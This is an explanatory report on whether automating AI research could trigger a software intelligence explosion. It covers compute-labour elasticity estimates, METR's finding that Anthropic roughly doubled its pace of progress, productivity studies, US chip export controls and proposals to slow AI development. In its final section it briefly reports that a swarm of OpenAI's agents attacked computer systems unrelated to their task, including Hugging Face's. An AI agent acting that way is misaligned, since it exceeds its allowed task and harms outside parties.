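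Fixed compute can prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of laboratories' research spending. At an elasticity of 1, research effort is then K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), so doubling labour alone raises it by only 26 per cent. Allowing for this means dividing r by three, which lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and brings all their central estimates below 1. If compute's share were half, the language-model figure would be 0.95. But Davidson thinks returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion at an elasticity of 1. The disagreement depends on whether better software also lets laboratories run more experiments on the same compute. If it does, dividing by three is too severe.

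### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies directly. A company that minimises its costs buys more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the size of that shift reveals the elasticity. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

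They got two incompatible answers. When they measured research compute in FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58, which means researchers could easily replace compute. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it would pay for. These experiments had become more expensive, because models grew faster than the price of computation fell, and the elasticity was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

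The second answer would nearly rule out a software explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 permits an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Both estimates are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs in the second version. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI suggests that experiments used several times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was. The headcounts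 also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The first version also has a weakness. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls these findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test, in which a laboratory gives its research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compares how much each team discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

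### Improvements that work only at large scale

Estimates of r also assume that a better algorithm is equally useful on any amount of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining old types of language model with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as training runs get larger contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6, or 9 per cent a year.

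Counting only the 9 per cent would be too strict. It would put r at about 0.1 and rule out a software explosion, but a laboratory that stopped adding chips would still have a great many, and algorithms that already work well at today's scale would remain useful. The laboratory would lose only the extra benefit those algorithms would have brought on larger future training runs.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. In it, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient.

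To measure the gain from the new algorithms without extra compute, the company should use them to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimate how much compute the old algorithms would have needed to match that smaller model. In Davidson's example, they would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the true gain is a factor of 2.5. He argues that the correction is small because companies probably measure progress every few months, and training runs grow only a little in that time. By contrast, a study that compares algorithms from 2012 with those from 2023 includes the effect of an enormous increase in compute.

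Even a small correction could move r across 1, though, because the estimates are so close to it. Reducing the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers its logarithm, and therefore r, by about a quarter, so an r of 1.3 would fall to just under 1. The example's numbers are made up, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real ones.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the bias may result partly from laboratories' choices. Laboratories expected much more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that would bring gains at larger scales. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of algorithms and find them. Nobody knows how many exist, because laboratories have never had to search for them seriously.

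### Before AI does all the research

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all of the research. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for the tasks it can already do, but progress is still limited by how quickly people finish the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

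Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. The return for capability is about 3.45, based on how quickly AI has become able to complete longer tasks, but it could be between 0.60 and 8.22. The return for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table above. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion.

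The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of them, and knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. In the model, a government could prevent an explosion by holding the return on efficiency at or below 1, which at the central estimate means lowering it by about 6 per cent. But the model leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot be used to judge whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion first.

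Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for a model across many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software progress) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, on the rough assumption that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. One unit of software progress multiplies efficiency by about 2.7, the number whose natural logarithm is 1, and raises the index by about 6.5 points. Each index point therefore has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

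The best available evidence gives a lower figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

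The true average is probably lower than 9 per cent, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only one input to research. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Even a clear speed-up, such as the one METR has measured at Anthropic, would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic has also been adding chips and staff.

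An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. AI is best at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, and some of these tasks leave little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double in efficiency. Or suppose training consists of two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further work on that step can save at most another $0.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts. They also think AI could improve quickly in software and mathematics but slowly at messier work, in which case its effects on the wider economy would lag well behind its benchmark scores.

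### Adding chips and the economy

When hardware is also growing, a software feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still help AI progress accelerate. Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023. In his compute-centric framework, effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. Automation raises economic output and speeds up research, companies spend more on chips, and effective compute grows faster still. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from performing 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. The result depends heavily on how much more effective compute the hardest tasks need than the easier ones, which nobody has measured.

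*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loops more generally. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the falling returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research combined with 5 per cent automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. This result depends heavily on the assumption that software research is fully automated, which AI has not yet achieved.

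The financial part of the loop already operates in the AI industry. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. But data centres and factories take time to build, so this loop can't run nearly as fast as a software loop.

AI can also progress quickly without any feedback. Genewein and colleagues use past trends alone to estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. They calculate that even if companies stopped increasing their spending, better hardware and more efficient software would still cut the cost of a given AI job by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

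That calculation assumes that software keeps improving threefold a year, a pace laboratories achieved while their staff and compute were growing rapidly. If research effort stopped growing and AI contributed nothing, the values of β used above imply that software would improve about five- to sevenfold over the next three years instead of 27-fold. This is much slower than an explosion, but many regulations would still be out of date by the time they took effect.

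Genewein and colleagues consider self-improvement one of four routes beyond human-level AI, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and large groups of cooperating AI systems. They expect frictions to eventually turn any explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but they don't know when. Developers might run out of good training data, though they may be able to replace it with data that AI systems generate through practice. More advanced models might need so much compute that efficiency gains hardly lower the cost of using them. Companies may also spend much of the extra compute on research and simulations rather than on serving customers. Tasks that still require people would hold up everything else, and the longer the delays, the more companies would gain by automating those tasks.

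## Observations of AI laboratories: how fast capability is changing

AI capability has grown faster since 2024, and its growth seems to have sped up again at one leading laboratory. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, found that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of this speed-up. But its estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

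### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because at first all models fail them and later all models get nearly full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one long scale. It uses item response theory, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a common form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

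score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty gets 73 per cent and one 30 points above gets 95 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Models don't all have to take the same tests, provided that enough of the tests overlap.

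The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, as in Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a 14-point gain is equivalent to using 8.6 times the training compute.

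The change of pace may have begun slightly earlier. A separate analysis by Epoch AI puts it in April 2024, when growth in the top score increased by 90 per cent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully, by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted results that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attributed to reasoning models. Since the acceleration, the top score among public models has followed a straight line, so reasoning models seem to have raised the speed of progress only once.

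Individual scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as half a year's progress. Scores can also overstate progress, because they rise faster than usefulness if developers train their models on tasks that resemble the tests.

### Time horizons

To measure an AI model's capability, METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then give the model the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human working time. The model's time horizon is the human working time at which the curve shows a 50 per cent success rate, regardless of how long the model takes.

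The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate. At 80 per cent, the horizon was only 27 minutes. If success falls with task length along the usual S-shaped curve, these two points imply 90 per cent success on tasks of about seven minutes and 30 per cent on tasks of 20 hours. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can rely on the model to do five hours of work unsupervised.

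From 2019 to 2024, the leading models' horizon doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. METR's *Featured Research* describes a follow-up on nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, where horizons grew at broadly similar rates. Growth in the original series has since sped up to about tenfold a year, measured with the tasks that METR revised in January 2026. Over the three years a government may need to respond, a five-hour horizon would grow to about a month of full-time work at the old rate and to two and a half years at the new one.

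METR's test suite has too few long tasks to show which rate will hold. The Decoder gives the number of samples as just 14. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the curve that researchers assume. METR added longer tasks in its January revision, but these are expensive to make. To time a 40-hour task, it has to pay a skilled person for a week, and preferably several people. Beyond about a day of human work, the time horizon is therefore a poor measure of how fast models are improving.

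### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders also see only the models that companies release, so METR examined Anthropic's internal research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, headcounts, algorithmic efficiency, the amount of code written and the cost of running AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

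METR had reasons to expect no great change in the pace of AI progress. Ideas get harder to find, and progress depends partly on compute, so much faster progress would probably require a large increase in something else. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that the pace had about doubled, though they disagreed among themselves.

Their main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to an online profile of Epoch AI, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. The table gives METR's estimates and an earlier one from Anthropic.

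| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| AECI, under other methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's estimate in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also plausible |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would previously have made in almost two years. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may be too low, making its later growth look steeper than it was, which would favour a figure near 1.4. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would favour a figure near 1.9.

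The result also relies on a few unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain for Anthropic, but they can't show whether other laboratories have sped up in the same way.

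METR says it could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so some of the later speed may be a return to normal. For example, Anthropic released its first reasoning model about five months after OpenAI did. The AECI also favours tasks with checkable answers. But METR could also be underestimating the change, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

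The largest difficulty is that readers can't judge the evidence for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the removed details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that much of the hidden evidence allows more than one interpretation. A doubling is therefore the best available estimate for Anthropic, but the case for some acceleration is much stronger than the case for that exact number.

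### Where the extra speed came from

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This finding is consistent with training compute still adding to capability at its usual rate, and it does not cover the chips that run Anthropic's AI agents.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, though it considers this very uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9, AI would have raised it from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes would have added the remaining 0.2. Those other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

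People still direct AI research and development. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures, which show that Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August and taken some part in more than 90 per cent. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic researchers told it there were early signs of such contributions.

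Anthropic's staff estimated far higher gains for themselves. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they had given half that figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast.

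The work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster a laboratory can go. If AI speeds up 55 per cent of a laboratory's work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, so the laboratory goes only about twice as fast. The unchanged work might include waiting for training runs to finish and deciding what to try next.

METR saw no convincing sign that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would halt progress within the next 12 months. It holds this view tentatively because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Whether the speed-up can reinforce itself depends on the returns to research, which the economic models try to estimate. One doubling at one company is too little evidence to settle how large those returns are.

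### Frontier models from modest training runs

A month after METR's report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high and that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability in recent years.

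Most of the year's Claude models used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, which is small by the standards of the industry's growth. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fivefold growth a year from there would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ by March 2026, at least 25 times as much. If an H100 sustains 40 per cent of its peak speed, 32,000 of them can do 10²⁶ operations in three months. The H100 dates from 2022, so chips available then would have been good enough to train these models if the methods had been known. A site with the capacity of Colossus 2 could do 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

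Kaplan's word "most" allows for exceptions, probably the largest models. The statement also describes only one company, and xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, used about five times Kaplan's figure.

Outside measurements of algorithmic efficiency make his claim about algorithms plausible. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on a common scale. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year, compared with the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues reported for AlexNet's level of performance.

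By the conversion used above, a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth about 12 index points a year, most of the 14 that the frontier has gained. Estimates of the efficiency gain range from threefold to tenfold a year, or 7 to 15 points. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute would add about 10 points to the 12, for a total of 22. This is well above the 14 observed, so at least one of the two rates is probably too high for recent years. Kaplan's remark suggests that it may be the compute rate.

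Transistors do not directly set the pace of AI. TSMC introduced no process in October 2025 that could explain a doubling at Anthropic a year later, and the models that achieved it mostly needed less computation than outsiders assumed. But computing power still matters to researchers looking for better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In one analysis, Anthropic counted more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once, all of which need chips. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a small training run can result from a very large research effort.

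Efficiency gains also weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, then three years from now a training run of 10²⁶ operations will achieve what takes 2 × 10²⁸ today. Smaller runs may miss some of these gains, because certain algorithms help only in larger ones.

### What developers gain and what they think they gain

The best-known evidence against a large speed-up is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it.

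The slowdown is out of date because the programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their misjudgement is more useful today. They thought jobs took 0.80 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overrated AI's benefit by a factor of about 1.5. In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable at the median. If these workers overrated the benefit by the same factor, the true figure would be between 0.9 and 1.3. This correction is crude, because the survey asked about value instead of time and the models had improved, but it is a good reason to distrust a poll result of 12.

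In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the trial with newer tools and more developers. In February, METR (2026) called the resulting data an unreliable signal. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half the tasks without AI. Those who refused probably expected to gain the most from AI, so the trial would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who applied.

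Company surveys have similar problems. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on one, but METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The survey's faults included a small sample and coarse questions.

Counting code is a way to measure productivity without asking people for their opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies a large gain. If the new code is as good as the old, it implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa 2026).

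In a simple model, research output is code^s × (other work)^(1−s), where s is the weight of code. If other work stays the same, an eightfold increase in code multiplies output by 8^s, which is 2 when s is a third and about 1.7 when s is a quarter. The result also depends on the quality of the code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

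*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that appeared shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, gives a lower estimate. It estimates that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by the time of writing. Overall progress would have sped up less, because research engineering is only one kind of work.

None of these studies can confirm METR's doubling, and the trial that found a slowdown can't refute it. Results from early 2025 concern models that predate the acceleration, and METR's estimate rests mainly on the models' test scores, which don't depend on how productive anyone feels. The productivity studies are more relevant to what caused the acceleration. If the real gains to researchers are small, AI can hardly account for 80 per cent of it.

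### Clear tasks and messy ones

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", where the instructions are complete and a computer or an expert can check the result. Much ordinary work is messier. An engineer has to find out what a customer needs, fit the solution into a system that other people maintain, and notice when the request was a mistake.

SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI models fix real faults in public software projects, using automatic tests to check each fix. METR asked maintainers of such projects to review fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected about half, according to METR's *Notes*. A model that scores 80 per cent might therefore produce acceptable work in only about 40 per cent of cases, unless someone gives it feedback and lets it try again.

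Rejections by maintainers reduce the capability that a score implies, but not necessarily the rate of growth. If maintainers always rejected half, useful work would double whenever the score did. Growth on messy tasks would be slower than growth in the score only if the share of rejected work were rising. METR made its comparison at one point in time, so the comparison can't show whether that share is rising. METR also says it doesn't know how far the acceleration at Anthropic extends to broader tasks.

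Revenue is an indirect check on capability, since customers pay for work that is useful to them. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration could have happened without either of the two main companies growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. Still, Anthropic's tenfold growth in sales would be hard to explain if the models were good only at tests.

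Outsiders can learn of a change in AI capability months after it happens, which delays any government that waits for public evidence before responding. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration under way at the time. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in nearly eight months.

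## Restrictions on computing power: what chip controls and slowdowns show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which created a rough natural experiment on how much the pace of AI depends on hardware. The leading Chinese laboratories have about a sixteenth of their American rivals' computing power, but their models are only six or seven months behind. They would probably be more than a year behind if they could not learn from American models. In autumn 2026 some American companies also began to slow themselves down. Estimates of how long such measures delay AI range from a few days to about a year, depending mainly on how much computing power they take away from research.

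### Chip controls since 2022

The first rules required a licence for chips that reached two limits at once. One was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links slowed to below the limit, and it later offered a similar version of the H100. The government took a year to change the rules to cover these chips.

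| Date | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that reach both limits, and for equipment to make advanced chips | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 in China |
| October 2023 | Link speed no longer counts | Sales of the A800 and H800 stop; Nvidia designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese makers of AI chips lose their main suppliers |
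| January 2025 | Worldwide limits on AI chip exports | The Trump administration drops them in May, before companies have to comply |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Sales stop; in the summer the government agrees to allow them for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | President Trump allows H200 sales for a 25% share; officials review applications case by case | Chinese companies can again apply for a chip at least as good as the H100 |

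The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory about a fifth faster. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model (inference), so the 2023 rules restricted training much more than inference.

Controls also act slowly because chips already sold keep working for years after a ban. In December 2024, more than a year after the government stopped the sale of H800 chips, DeepSeek released V3, a model it had trained on 2,048 of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tighter controls and supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

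### What a sixteenfold disadvantage costs

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the leading American models by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, uses six to seven months as its baseline. The true gap may be about two months longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

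The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated how large the gap ought to be. ChinaTalk reports its finding that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by past gains from extra compute, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. A simple formula gives a similar answer:

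lag = ln(ratio of compute) / ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

With a ratio of 16 and the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the lag is about 14 months. If effective compute instead grows thirtyfold a year (fivefold from larger training runs and sixfold from better algorithms), the lag is about ten months.

A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling accounts for a little over three months. At that rate, a company that lost half its chips overnight would fall back about three months. Slower growth in compute would set it back further in the long run, because the gap would widen every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too, so a horizon that had doubled every seven months would take 14 months to double. This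 result assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, which rules out a software explosion by assumption.

### Why the gap is smaller than the chip shortage suggests

Chinese laboratories have made up about half of the expected 13-month lag. The Institute for Progress attributes roughly 6.5 months to distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It based this estimate on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader saves somewhat more time, because a laboratory that waits a few months can also buy the same training data and practice tasks far more cheaply, copy proven methods or steal secrets. It estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months without any such help.

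In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected answers from 16 million exchanges with its models to copy them. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these. In September Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. It has since hidden its models' full reasoning and added filters, and early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data collected by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation is worth half a year of progress, the Chinese lag should now grow, unless the companies find ways round the new barriers. They may well do so in programming, where customers can still see every action a model takes and test whether its code works.

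Smuggling makes the chip shortage look worse than it is. Suppose counting smuggled chips lowered the ratio from 16 to 8. The expected lag would fall from 13 months to just under ten, and copying would have to explain only about three months instead of 6.5. Stockpiles bought before each ban have a similar effect, though it fades as the chips age.

Efficiency gains are a weaker explanation. DeepSeek came close to some American models in early 2025 at a lower cost, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that DeepSeek's progress made the controls more important. A more efficient method also helps competitors once they learn of it, and they can run it on more chips. ChinaTalk adds that laboratories with more compute can try more experiments, so they should find more of these methods.

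The comparison measures the effect of having fewer chips, which is not quite the effect of export controls, because American companies also spend far more on AI and would probably have a large lead in computing power without any controls. Still, the comparison suggests that hardware matters, and that companies with fewer chips can make up much of the difference as long as someone else is ahead.

### Compute thresholds in law

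Lawmakers also use compute to decide which models need special rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as in a 2023 federal order that President Trump revoked in 2025. Companies can estimate training compute before training starts, which they can't do with a test score.

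Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training compute, including these thresholds. To keep covering models of the same capability after three years, lawmakers would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to about 4 × 10²⁴ if efficiency triples each year, or 5 × 10²³ if it improves sixfold each year.

DeepSeek V3 already falls below both thresholds. Training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the European threshold and about a sixth of what GPT-4 took, although V3 beats the original GPT-4 on most tests. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so they may not count as frontier models in California. That depends on whether Anthropic's figure includes all the later training that the Californian definition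 counts.

Caputo (2025) also points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the laws assume developers improve models mainly through larger pretraining runs. But reasoning models gain much of their ability from extra computation when they answer, which does not count towards the thresholds. The European Commission can partly remedy this by lowering its threshold or designating individual models below it, if officials notice the problem in time.

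### The companies' own slowdowns

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", or deliberately slowing, the automation of AI research. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. Its first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Its second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

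Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned how to control powerful models from the weak ones available then. He argues that even an extra year or two of safety work now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed first embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, then agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and finally coordinating with China.

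Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan, but Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China.

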